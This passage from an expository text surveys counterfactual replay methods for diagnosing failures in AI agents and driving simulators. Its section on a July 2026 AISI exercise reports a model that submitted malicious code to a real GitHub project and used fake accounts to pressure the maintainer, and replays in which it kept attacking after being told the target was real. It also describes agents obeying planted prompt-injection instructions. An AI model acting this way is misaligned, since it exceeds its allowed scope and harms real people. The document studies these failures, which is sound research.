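The most direct counterfactual oracle is the system itself. An investigator returns it to an earlier state, changes something, and runs it again to see whether the outcome still occurs. The result reflects the system's actual behavior, including behavior that nobody understands well enough to model. This is a large advantage with AI agents, because nobody can write a usable equation for how a language model picks its next action. Developers use the same kind of oracle when they suppress an event in a faulty program and run the program again.

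The method works only if the investigator can restore the earlier state. The agent's actions must also be reversible or confined to a sandbox, since a replayed agent may send another email or issue another refund. Shah uses mocked tools for this reason and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. Every run also costs money. An agent may take dozens of steps, each step can be changed in many ways, and each change needs several runs because the agent behaves randomly.

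### The replay procedure

Let aₜ be the agent's action at step t, and let oₜ be what it observes as a result, such as a tool's reply. The investigator then does the following:

1. Restore the environment and the agent's history to what they were just before step t.
2. Change one action, one observation or one part of the history.
3. Let the same agent continue by itself to the end of the task.
4. Judge the outcome by the same criterion as in the original run.
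5. Repeat several times, and compare the results with replays in which nothing changed.

For step 1, the investigator can load a saved snapshot or repeat the recorded actions from the beginning. Repeating the actions takes longer but needs no snapshot. It fails if the environment responds differently the second time.

Shah's open-source tool, Causal Agent Replay, offers five kinds of change at step t. The investigator can let the agent choose its action again, force a particular action, replace an observation, edit the history, or swap in a different model from that point on. For the agent that paid a refund it should have refused, the investigator could edit the history to remove the planted instruction from the customer's message, or swap the model to test whether another one would have paid too.

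These replays usually answer the forward-looking question, with fresh random draws from step t onward. Answering the retrospective question would require the original draws, and a company that hosts a model may not offer a way to repeat them. Shah points out that a hosted model's output can vary even at temperature 0, where it should always choose the most probable token. One reason is that rounding errors depend on how many requests the server processes together. A model run locally with a fixed seed, one request at a time, did replay exactly.

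### Finding the decisive step

The basic test in Causal Agent Replay varies only the randomness in the agent's choices. The investigator keeps every action before step t, lets the agent choose again at step t and continue to the end, repeats this K times, and counts how often the bad outcome occurs. If the agent narrowly decided on the refund, choosing again will often prevent it.

Replaying from step t also re-runs every later step. Suppose the agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, and then issues the refund. If we replay from the lookup, the agent also makes its decision again, so the refund rate may fall even though the lookup had nothing to do with the mistake. We therefore can't use the size of the effect to locate the cause.

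Shah's solution is to choose the latest step at which replaying still has a statistically detectable effect. This step is the "point of commitment," the last moment at which a new choice could rescue the run. In a synthetic three-step model where Shah had made the middle step decisive, the rule correctly picked that step.

A weakness of the rule is that the effects it can detect depend on the number of replays. Suppose the agent backs out at the payment step in 2% of replays. With 20 replays, there is a 67% chance of never seeing this, and the rule would then point to the earlier decision. With 2,000 replays, the small effect would be clear and the rule would point to the payment. An investigator can avoid this problem by deciding in advance how large an effect has to be to count.

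### Splitting credit between steps

A single point of commitment is also misleading when two steps cause a failure together. Suppose a run fails only if both steps go wrong, as they did in the original run, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again. The chance of failure then depends on which of the original actions we keep.

| Original actions kept | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
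| Neither | 9% |
| First step only | 30% |
| Second step only | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Together, the two original actions raise the chance of failure by 91 percentage points. If we add the first action and then the second, the first accounts for 21 points and the second for 70. Adding them in the opposite order swaps the two figures. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly, averages over all possible orders and gives each action 45.5 points.

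Shah used this case, with a third step that had no influence, to validate the tool. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and they added up to 0.909, compared with a correct total of 0.91. The basic test would assign 0.91 to the first step, because replaying from there redraws both steps, and 0.70 to the second, which together far exceed the total effect. Under the point-of-commitment rule, only the second step would count as the cause, although both were necessary for the failure.

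With n steps there are 2ⁿ combinations of actions to keep, so Causal Agent Replay samples orders of the steps at random, pairs each order with its reverse, and stops when it reaches a budget. It reruns a combination each time it comes up, because reusing earlier results would save money but make the estimates look more certain than they are.

Shah validated both methods only on synthetic models. These were a sensible place to start because the correct answers are known, but the results do not show how well the methods work on real agents. Shapley values in particular require keeping a later action while redrawing an earlier one. In a real run, this could mean refunding an order that the agent never looked up.

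### Placebo replays

An agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt even if nothing is changed. A placebo replay measures how often this happens by restoring the same state, repeating the agent's original action, and letting the agent continue.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built placebos into a benchmark that tests how well language models diagnose other models' failures. The failures come from OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online retailer, where a small "worker" model handles tasks such as compensation for late deliveries. The diagnosing model reads the whole failed run, chooses a step, and proposes one replacement action, but it can't pass instructions to the worker. The benchmark software repeats the recorded actions up to that step and checks that every observation matches the record byte for byte. It then executes the replacement and lets the worker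 continue.

Let Y be 1 if a continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails. The score for replacing the original action aₜ with a′ is

score(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ),

where each sum covers k continuations. Canale and Soulis use five continuations for each term and give the result in percentage points. If the worker succeeds in four of five runs after the replacement and one of five after the placebo, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 points. Everything after step t happens afresh in both groups, so the comparison isolates the action at step t, which the basic test in Causal Agent Replay does not.

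The researchers kept only stable failures, meaning that the worker failed at least two of three attempts at the task and then recovered in at most one of five placebo replays from its first irreversible action. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each. Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 diagnosing models, with 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). No difference between two models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is best. There were five failures that none of the models could repair.

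In the placebo replays, which started from randomly chosen steps with nothing changed, the worker succeeded 27.7% of the time, so a useless diagnosis would have appeared to work in more than a quarter of the runs. When the 62 runs were replayed from the first irreversible action, they had recovered only 3.5% of the time. In a different collection of failures that Canale and Soulis cite, unguided re-runs repaired only 6.9%. An investigator therefore can't use a placebo rate measured on another system, or even at another step of the same run.

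One failure shows how much adjacent steps can differ. In a 44-step run, the worker paid compensation but failed the final check because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The 13 models proposed the following repairs.

| Step | Replacement | Models | Successes after replacement | Successes after placebo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | A new email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
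| 43 | A new email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up an order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | A different refund amount | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The placebo at step 43 repeats the faulty email, and the worker rarely recovers. The placebo at step 42 repeats the last refund and lets the worker write the email again, which fixes the problem in three of five runs, so the email was the decisive action. The checker had found no fault with the refunds, so the model that changed one of them introduced a new error.

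Five runs give only a rough estimate for any one failure. Three successes out of five are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Averaging over 62 failures removes much of this noise, but a developer with a single failure to explain needs more runs.

Replay becomes less informative as agents become more reliable. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger worker and found only three that recurred in 210 attempts. In placebo replays, the worker recovered from these 60%, 80% and 80% of the time. When the placebo succeeds 80% of the time, even a perfect repair can raise the success rate by only 20 percentage points, and distinguishing it from no repair takes many runs. They estimate that continuations by a leading model would also take 10 to 100 times as much computing power as those by their small workers, which was beyond their budget.

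### Why a repair may not identify the original cause

A worker might skip reading the refund policy at step 5 and pay the wrong amount at step 40. Correcting either step would repair the run, and Canale and Soulis give credit for either correction. They argue that an operator mainly needs a correction that works, but acknowledge that a study of why agents fail would also need labels for the original mistakes.

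Both steps pass the but-for test, so both are actual causes under Halpern's definition. A harmless action can also pass the test. Suppose the worker looked up an order at step 20, and a diagnosing model replaces the lookup with reading the policy. The run now succeeds, so the lookup passes, but only because its replacement supplied something missing from the rest of the run. An investigator who wants to find the original mistake should therefore limit replacements to corrected versions of the same action.

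This matters because many successful repairs add information. In ReplayRCA, 419 replacements made the worker read something it had skipped, and these scored 41.1 points on average. Another 373 redid the faulty operation directly and averaged 46.5. The two groups involved different mixtures of failures, so the difference in average scores may not mean much.

Early repairs also give the worker more chances to go wrong again. In a second test, models supervised the same 62 runs without knowing how they would end, and could replace one action just before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when diagnosing failures afterward but 30.6 as a live supervisor. As a supervisor, it tended to step in early, and 81% of its interventions made the worker read something, after which the worker could still repeat its mistake. The three other models that did both tasks showed no significant difference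 between the two.

### Checking the restored state

A replay can go wrong before the investigator changes anything, because the restored state may differ from the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes that researchers publish a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and an unedited reference run. None of the agent replay methods the paper surveys came with one. These included Causal Agent Replay; DoVer, which edits a plan or message at a saved checkpoint; and REFLECT, which adds a repair message to a recorded conversation.

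Their own experiment shows why the reference run is necessary. They used AgentCE-Bench, a set of tasks in which tools fail at random at a chosen rate, and saved snapshots at 24 points. A fixed script that knew the correct answers replaced the language model and retried any failed tool call, up to ten attempts, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment. Each restored snapshot had the same hash, or digital fingerprint, as the saved one.

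The researchers gave each of the 24 states its own random seed and compared the restored copies with one another and with the live run.

| Comparison | Differences, 5% tool failures | Differences, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy with live run, after also saving the random stream's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
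| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions, with live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Final grades | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots had not recorded how far the program had advanced through its list of random numbers. If the live run had used 12 numbers when the researchers took the snapshot, it would continue with the 13th, while every restored copy would start again from the first. The copies would all encounter the same tool failures, but not the ones in the live run, so comparing only the copies would make the replay look perfect.

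A common seed had hidden the problem. In an earlier version of the experiment without a common seed, five restored copies did not all give the same result in 17 of 24 states at the lower failure rate and 22 of 24 at the higher one.

The script retried failed calls until they worked, so the final grades never differed, and checking only the grades would have missed the error. A language model might instead respond to a failed call by changing its plan, which could alter the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this, so their experiment shows that a restored state can be wrong but not how often this leads to a wrong explanation.

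The error matters most for retrospective questions, because answering them requires the same tool failures as in the live run. For forward-looking questions, fresh draws are acceptable, but they must differ between runs. Five copies that all hit the same tool failures give only one sample of the environment's randomness.

Snapshots can fail in other ways too. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the researchers restored the database files, but the program kept using a copy in memory and gave no error message. They also sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted language model, and none of the four pairs of responses matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Four pairs is a very small sample, but it is enough to show that exact replay of a hosted model can't be assumed. Where exact replay is unavailable, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend testing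 whether restored and live runs produce similar distributions of outcomes, within a margin chosen in advance.

### Changing the history without changing the world

Even a perfectly restored state can be the wrong one for the question. Suppose the agent has already paid the refund, and an investigator edits the history to remove any mention of it. The money has still left the account, so if the agent checks the order, it will find a refund that is missing from its history.

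This edit tests the effect of what the agent remembers in a world where the refund has happened, not what would have followed if the agent had never paid. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restoring a state from before the mistake, or changing the history and the world together. The state of the world can matter a great deal. In ChainSWE, a test they cite in which coding agents fix a series of bugs, the agents fixed 58.9% when they started each fix from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

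Conversations present a similar problem, because the recorded user cannot react to an edit. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 237 conversations in which a model did worse when given a task in pieces than when given it all at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged," kept all the user's recorded messages, and had the model regenerate its later replies. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one such edit improved the final result.

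But a real user might have responded differently to "Acknowledged." If the system had misunderstood the task in its original reply and the user's next message was a correction, the replay would still include that correction, even though the misunderstanding was gone. Li and colleagues state this limit and define their effects as applying only to the recorded user messages. They could have re-run the simulated user, which adapted its messages in the original conversations, but a change in the result might then have come from the user's new messages.

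Some of the 63.7% may also be due to chance. Li and colleagues compared each edited replay with the recorded result and tested about six edits per conversation, any of which could have improved the result by chance. They ran the models at temperature 0, which should reduce this effect but may not eliminate it with hosted models.

### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), this caused no real-world harm.

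The model had called the people it targeted "personas," so it may have attacked because it thought they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replay in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, the model's history is periodically condensed into a summary. The researchers produced such a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications. These indicated in various ways that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers ran 25 continuations for each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, with up to 50 turns per continuation.

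Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, just as often as it did with none. The researchers then kept the 16 clarifications and added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack. With both in place, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Supplying the information about the maintainer did not cancel the attack, so a lack of that information does not explain why the model went ahead at that point. An explicit prohibition usually did cancel it. This is much stronger evidence than the model's stated reasons. When the researchers asked the model directly, it said more often than not, after about four clarifications, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but predictions of its behavior based on those answers would have been wrong.

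The researchers also continued the same transcript with other models. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but several others often did, even when they said in response to a question that it would harm a real person. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it too often recognized that its surroundings were simulated, a problem discussed in a later section.

The replay used the real model, but another language model simulated the tools' responses, so no action could reach GitHub. This was necessary for safety, though it means the results depend partly on how realistic those responses were.

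Even the runs with no clarifications used an altered summary. The original had described real people and parts of the environment as simulated, and the researchers made that wording neutral in every run. The model attacked anyway, so the misleading wording wasn't necessary for the attack to continue. We can't tell from this experiment whether it had helped to start the attack.

The edited summaries also said the model had learned that the maintainer was real, but still described its preparations for the attack. A model that had known this from the beginning might never have made those preparations. In one of the runs with the explicit prohibition, Mythos 5 noticed that the summary contradicted itself, reasoned about the contradiction, and attacked. The results therefore show how hard the attack was to stop once the model had prepared it, and may understate how much the same information would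 have helped earlier.

The rates also depend on the starting point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of the 43 original runs with Mythos 5, or 21%. Anthropic also replayed the incident from a chosen point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of those replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 21% and the 83% measure somewhat different behavior, but we would expect a gap in this direction. By the chosen point, the model had already found the project and run out of easier options, so the higher rate applies only to runs that get that far. To find out what led the model there, an investigator would have to restore an earlier state and run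 longer replays, many of which would never reach the attack.

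## Testing on a simulator or a learned model

A simulator avoids the main drawbacks of re-running the real system. An investigator can set any variable, restart from any saved state, and crash a car as often as necessary without hurting anyone. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that on-road tests put people at risk from the failures they are meant to find. An investigator can also easily change one thing at a time in a simulator, which real roads do not allow. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark built on the driving simulator CARLA, pairs each altered route with an ordinary one at the same location and with the same traffic, so the alteration is the only planned difference.

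However, results from a simulator describe the simulated system. This didn't limit the LiteRacer studies, because the car they investigated existed only in the simulator. If a real car has crashed, the results apply to it only as far as someone has checked that the simulator matches it.

If the simulator produces crashes less readily than the real system, an intervention may appear to prevent a crash that would still have happened, and the investigator reports a false cause. The investigator can also miss a cause if the simulator produces crashes too readily, because the crash may persist there when the intervention would have prevented it in the real system.

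### The same car in simulation and in reality

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) measured the mismatch with a small physical car on indoor tracks and a simulated copy of it. The study tested a neural network that steered directly from camera images and a modular driving system that located obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path around them and followed it.

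Each system drove in up to four set-ups: the real car, a full simulation, the real car with simulated sensor data, and "mixed reality," in which the researchers inserted virtual objects into the real car's sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving its lane.

| Driving system | Scenario | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
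|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network | Hard obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network | Unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular | Easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular | Hard obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular | Unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

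The simulator overestimated failures in one setting and underestimated them in the other. With the hard obstacles, the neural network failed every simulated run but no real ones. In the unfamiliar room, the results were reversed. There were few runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

The two middle set-ups help explain the errors. With the hard obstacles, the neural network still failed when it drove the real car using simulated images, but it stopped failing when it got real images with virtual obstacles added. The simulated images were therefore enough to cause the failures, even with real physics. The researchers had trained the network on real camera images, so the simulated ones may have looked too different. In the unfamiliar room, the simulated images were probably too easy, because they lacked the visual clutter that confused the network in the real room.

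For the modular system, the researchers ran a counterfactual test on the real car. They bypassed the depth sensor and gave the path planner the true positions of the obstacles. Failures fell from 4 of 8 runs to none, which suggests that errors in locating the obstacles caused them. The simulator could not have revealed this because its depth data was too clean to produce the failures.

### Errors in the physics

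The simulated car also moved differently. When the researchers replayed the same throttle commands on both cars, the real car traveled 2.87 meters and the simulated car traveled 0.87 meters farther, an error of 30%. When they replayed the same steering commands, the simulated car's left turns had a radius 45% smaller than the real car's. The error for right turns was only 14%. The researchers suspect that the simulator's settings had been tuned on right turns. If so, anyone who checked the simulator only on right turns would have overestimated its accuracy.

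Errors of this kind matter less when the driving system can correct them. When the modular system was given the true obstacle positions, its paths in the simulator and on the real track were 0.25 meters apart by the researchers' measure, compared with 1.37 meters when it had to locate the obstacles itself. The simulator was therefore a reasonable oracle for questions about planning but a poor one for questions about sensing. Similarly, engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practices at several companies, found lighting, shadows and sensor behavior especially hard to reproduce.

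A second simulator can expose some of these errors. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows one lane-keeping system on the same road in three simulators. The car reached its destination in all three, but its driving counted as a failure in two. If simulators disagree, at least one must misrepresent the real car, but even simulators that agree may share an error, such as sensor data that is too clean.

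### Road users who follow a recording

Investigators can also rebuild a real traffic scene from driving logs or crash reports. In the simplest version, all the other road users repeat their recorded movements, which works as long as the car under test behaves as it originally did. If a test changes the car's behavior, the other road users don't react to the change.

Suppose a car hit a pedestrian, and an investigator wants to know whether braking a second earlier would have prevented the collision. In the altered run, the car brakes early, but the van behind it keeps to its recorded speed and rear-ends it, a collision that an attentive van driver would have avoided. A dangerous maneuver may also look safe. If a cyclist originally swerved to avoid the car, the recorded cyclist will swerve in every altered run, whatever the car does. The replayed conversations in the previous section had the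 same weakness.

The alternative is to replace the recordings with models of drivers who react, but the result then depends on those models. In a crash reconstruction, estimating what another driver would have done requires a model of that driver and of everyone who would have responded to that driver. An investigator can at least vary the assumptions, for example by trying reaction times from half a second to two seconds, and report whether the conclusion changes.

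### Different results from identical runs

Many simulators do not give the same result every time. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study that found potentially inconsistent results in a third of its driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator. The causes included software bugs and the rendering engine.

Timing can also make identical simulations give different results. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control* (2026) reports that results varied across 30 runs of the same simulation, even without simulated sensor noise. One reason was that the simulator consisted of several programs running side by side, so small differences in computing time affected when each program received its data. Fixing the random seed does not remove this kind of variation.

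The randomness can also come from the system under test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a program that assigns elevators to passengers. The simulated building is deterministic, but the program searches for good assignments partly at random, so the same passengers can get different elevators on different runs. An investigator should keep this variation because it is a property of the real system, whereas variation caused by the simulator is an error.

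In either case, one run per query is no longer enough. Suppose a crash fails to recur in 20% of unchanged runs. An investigator who removes 15 irrelevant obstacles one at a time, with one run each, should expect about three of them to look like causes. Placebo runs reveal this problem, as they do when an investigator replays an AI agent.

Repeating runs can be slow. Scenarios collected for *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took an average of about 13 minutes each in CARLA, and the longest took over two hours to simulate a few minutes of driving. The guided search described earlier needed a median of 399 runs for crashes with 15 obstacles. At 13 minutes per run, those runs would take about three and a half days on one machine, without repeating any of them.

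### Why accuracy on recorded data is not enough

A learned model can produce answers much faster. Developers train it on records of what a system did and what happened next, and it then predicts the outcome of an action. Such a model is often called a world model. The usual test compares its predictions with recorded events that were not in its training data. A model can pass this test and still be a poor counterfactual oracle.

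One reason is that the recorded actions were responses to circumstances. Suppose that in a model's data, 10% of hard braking is followed by a collision, compared with 0.1% of ordinary driving, because drivers brake hard when they see danger. If the model's inputs don't include the danger, it can predict collisions fairly well from the braking alone. But if an investigator asks what would have happened without the braking, the model will predict that the car would have been safer. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that such a comparison draws on other episodes, in which the situation may have been different.

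Another reason is that a test may force a variable to a value that the model rarely or never encountered in training. Accuracy on recorded events is weak evidence of accuracy in such cases, because the recordings contain few of them.

### Learned models that find too many causes

*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a learned model identified causes in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent pushed a block among obstacles, and in another, a ball bounced off a paddle and hit bricks. The researchers knew the right answers because the simulator recorded which objects had interacted.

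The researchers trained a neural network to predict the next state, gave one object many random positions, and counted the object as a cause if the predicted outcome changed by more than a threshold. This test was wrong 41% of the time for the block and 35% for the ball. Guessing would have been wrong about 50% of the time, since about half the cases involved an interaction. The researchers report that the method often found too many causes. They mainly blame overfitting, which left the network unreliable on values unlike its training data. Some random positions were also impossible in the game.

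However, the 41% error reflects both the network's bad predictions and a disagreement about what counts as a cause. Moving a distant obstacle directly in front of the block would stop the block, so a test using even a perfect model could count the obstacle as a cause, as would Halpern's 2015 definition. The researchers' answer key does not, because the obstacle never touched anything. Their own method avoids random positions and instead trains one network to predict the outcome from as few objects as possible and another to choose those objects. Its error rates were 13% for the block and 3.6% for the ball.

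*Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the narrower question of whether an object would have moved differently if another object had been absent. The method requires training data in which objects are sometimes absent, so that absence is not entirely new to the model. It then compares the probability of the actual outcome with and without the other object, and counts a large difference as an interaction.

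If a combination of objects is unfamiliar, the model may still give the actual outcome a low probability because it predicts poorly there, and this can be mistaken for an interaction. The researchers trained a second network on the test's results and used its outputs instead, partly because they expected it to handle unfamiliar cases better.

### Using what actually happened

Even a learned model that is accurate under interventions can fail on a retrospective question, because it lacks information about the hidden conditions of the original event. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat pushed by an unseen current. A standard model predicts where the boat would end up on average with a different heading, but the investigator wants to know where it would have ended up with that heading in the same current. The paper proves that more recorded data or a larger model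 alone cannot solve this problem because, as with the four rules earlier, each record shows the result of only one action.

The paper's solution is to add the predicted effect of changing the action to the outcome that actually occurred:

estimated outcome = actual outcome + prediction for the new action − prediction for the original action.

Suppose the model predicts that the boat will travel 10 meters north on its original heading and 4 meters on another. On the original heading, the boat traveled 12 meters. The extra 2 meters came from the current. The method assumes that the current would have added the same amount on the other heading, so the estimate for that heading is 4 + 2, or 6 meters.

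This is exact if the hidden influence adds to the effect of the action, as in the root-cause method that recovers noise by subtraction. The paper shows that it is also a good approximation over short periods when the action and the hidden influence act as separate forces. Halving the period then cuts the bound on the relative error to about a quarter.

The method fails when the hidden influence changes the strength of the action. Suppose a worn motor delivers 80% of what the controller commands, and the model expects 100%. A command of 10 produces 8, a shortfall of 2. For a command of 5, the method subtracts the same 2 and predicts 3, but the motor would have produced 4. Sudden contact between objects can also make the approximation inaccurate.

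The researchers tested the method in simulators, where they could re-run an event with a different action and the same hidden disturbance. In four simulated systems, the standard models explained 38% to 46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes. With the correction, the same models explained 86% to 96%. On a fifth system, an underwater vehicle, the corrected models reached 90% to 94%, but only with 16 times as much training data.

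They also looked for actions that would have reached a goal in the original event. With the corrected model, they found one in 35% to 69% of events. A planner with a perfect simulator but no information about what had happened succeeded in 14% to 23%. Even a perfect simulator is therefore a poor oracle for a single past event unless the investigator can recover that event's conditions.

### Surrogates for a slow simulator

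A surrogate is a model that stands in for a system or a resource-intensive simulator and needs fewer resources to run. One example is the model that DeCaF learns from earlier runs.

A surrogate meant to answer counterfactual questions should have interventions in its training data. Developers can run a simulator twice from the same starting state with the same random draws, change one variable in the second run, and train the surrogate on the difference. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* recommends such paired simulations. They remove the problem in the braking example because the developer's program chooses the action, so no hidden danger influences it.

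Developers should then measure how well the surrogate agrees with the simulator on interventions not used in training. For a numerical outcome, such as a boat's position, they can report the share of variation the surrogate explains, as in the study above. For a yes-or-no oracle, they can count how often the two agree about whether the outcome still occurs.

A surrogate can have high overall accuracy and still be useless. If only 5% of interventions prevent a crash, a surrogate that always predicts a crash will agree with the simulator 95% of the time and never find a cause. Developers should therefore report what share of the crash-preventing interventions the surrogate found, and what share of the ones it predicted actually prevented the crash. Explaining a high share of the variation is not enough either, because a position error of a few centimeters can turn a near miss into a collision.

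### Language models as predictors

An investigator who cannot re-run an AI agent can use a language model to predict what would have happened. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) does this for some tasks. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections. The method then works out whether the agent would have succeeded with each one, and counts the step as responsible if any correction leads to success. It runs the corrected code for programming tasks and uses another language model to predict the result for web-browsing tasks.

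| Benchmark | Task | How the method judged corrections | Failed runs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Python programming | Ran the code | 41.2% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | Unclear | 52.4% |
| SealQA Hard | Questions requiring web search | Prediction | 21.9% |
| MedBrowseComp | Medical questions requiring web search | Prediction | 44.5% |

(The paper describes GSM8K as using prediction in some places and re-execution in others.)

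The researchers manually checked 30 predicted repairs from each browsing benchmark. On SealQA Hard, they judged 20 correct and 2 incorrect, and could not decide about 8. On MedBrowseComp, they judged 25 correct and 4 incorrect, and could not decide about 1. The share judged correct is 91% on SealQA Hard and 86% on MedBrowseComp if the undecided repairs are excluded, or 67% and 83% if they are counted as incorrect.

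These checks show that people often agreed with the predictions, but not that the agent would have succeeded. For example, if a correction changes a search query, someone has to run the agent with the new query to learn what it would have found and done next.

The prompt for proposing corrections also contained the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When the researchers removed the answer, the success rate of individual proposals fell from 63% to 41% on SealQA Hard and from 65% to 59% on MedBrowseComp. On the programming tasks, where tests checked the code, the rate rose from 54% to 61%. Some of the predicted repairs may therefore have depended on information that the agent could not have had.

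### Reading the transcript without a re-run

Other methods ask a model to read the transcript and name the decisive step. AgentLocate, for example, defines that step as the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome. But it relies on a model's reasoning about what the correction would have done and, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, never makes the correction.

On the Who&When benchmark, the best model that reads only the transcript names the right step only about 14% of the time. Later benchmarks have tried to improve the tests. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 labels that its developers created by replaying a run up to a chosen step and inserting one error, so they know where the error began. LongRCA uses longer runs. TraceElephant provides fuller records and environments that researchers can rerun, which improved attribution.

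High accuracy can be just as misleading, because a model could score well on some test suites without tracing any causes. Canale and Soulis cite a 2026 study by Naagarajan and Streif, which found that always naming the last step as the decisive one was correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test suites. On failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by replay, the same rule did little better than chance. In Canale and Soulis's own replays, a strong model scored 17.1 points lower when it was forced to correct the last step than when it could choose which step to correct.

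Counting patterns across many transcripts does not solve the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined agent runs containing planted instructions, some in replies from online services and others in local files. Service replies carried the instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of the task pairs that the researchers could classify, so the first figure does not show that agents trust service replies too much. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found no clear effect of where the instructions appeared.

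### Validating an oracle under intervention

The small-car experiment shows why ordinary runs are not enough to validate a simulator. With the easy obstacles, the simulator's results matched the real car's perfectly because neither driving system failed in the simulator or on the real car, so an engineer who tested only those obstacles would have approved the simulator.

The hard scenario used the same track and changed only the obstacles' positions, so we can treat the change as an intervention. The simulator was wrong about its effect on both systems. Moving the obstacles did not change the neural network's failures on the real car, but raised them from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5 in the simulator. It raised the modular system's failures from 0 of 5 to 4 of 8 on the real car, but did not change them in the simulator. Mixed reality matched the real car's failure counts each time. It also keeps much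 of a simulator's convenience, because the car can hit virtual obstacles harmlessly and an investigator can remove them between runs. However, it still requires a physical car, and its success with a small indoor car may not carry over to a full-size one.

Few studies test simulators this way. Of the 235 studies in the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 107 compared sensor data or perception and 96 compared driving behavior. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and 8 reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. A counterfactual oracle, however, has to determine correctly whether the failure occurs. More realistic images may help, but they do not show that the simulator's outcome is correct.

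An investigator can validate a simulator for causal use by running a sample of the search's planned interventions on both the simulator and the real system, then comparing which ones cancel the outcome. The sample should include cases close to the boundary between failure and success, where small errors matter most. If either system is random, each intervention needs several runs on both. The investigator should count false cancellations and missed ones separately, because they lead to different mistakes.

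The sample has to be fairly large. If the two systems agree on all of 20 randomly chosen interventions, we can be 95% confident only that they agree on more than 86% of such interventions. To be equally confident that they agree on more than 95%, we need about 60 interventions with no disagreements. The result also applies only to the kind of intervention tested, so a simulator that passes a test on right turns must still be tested on left turns.

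The same standard can apply to language models. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept attributions from a method that does not re-run each case if researchers had validated it by running interventions on a representative set of cases and had reported its uncertainty. CausalFlow's programming tasks would be a convenient place to start, because a language model could predict the result of each correction before the code runs. Browsing tasks would need a separate test, because predicting what a program will do is different from predicting what an agent will find on the web.

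## Testing on a causal model written by hand or derived from code

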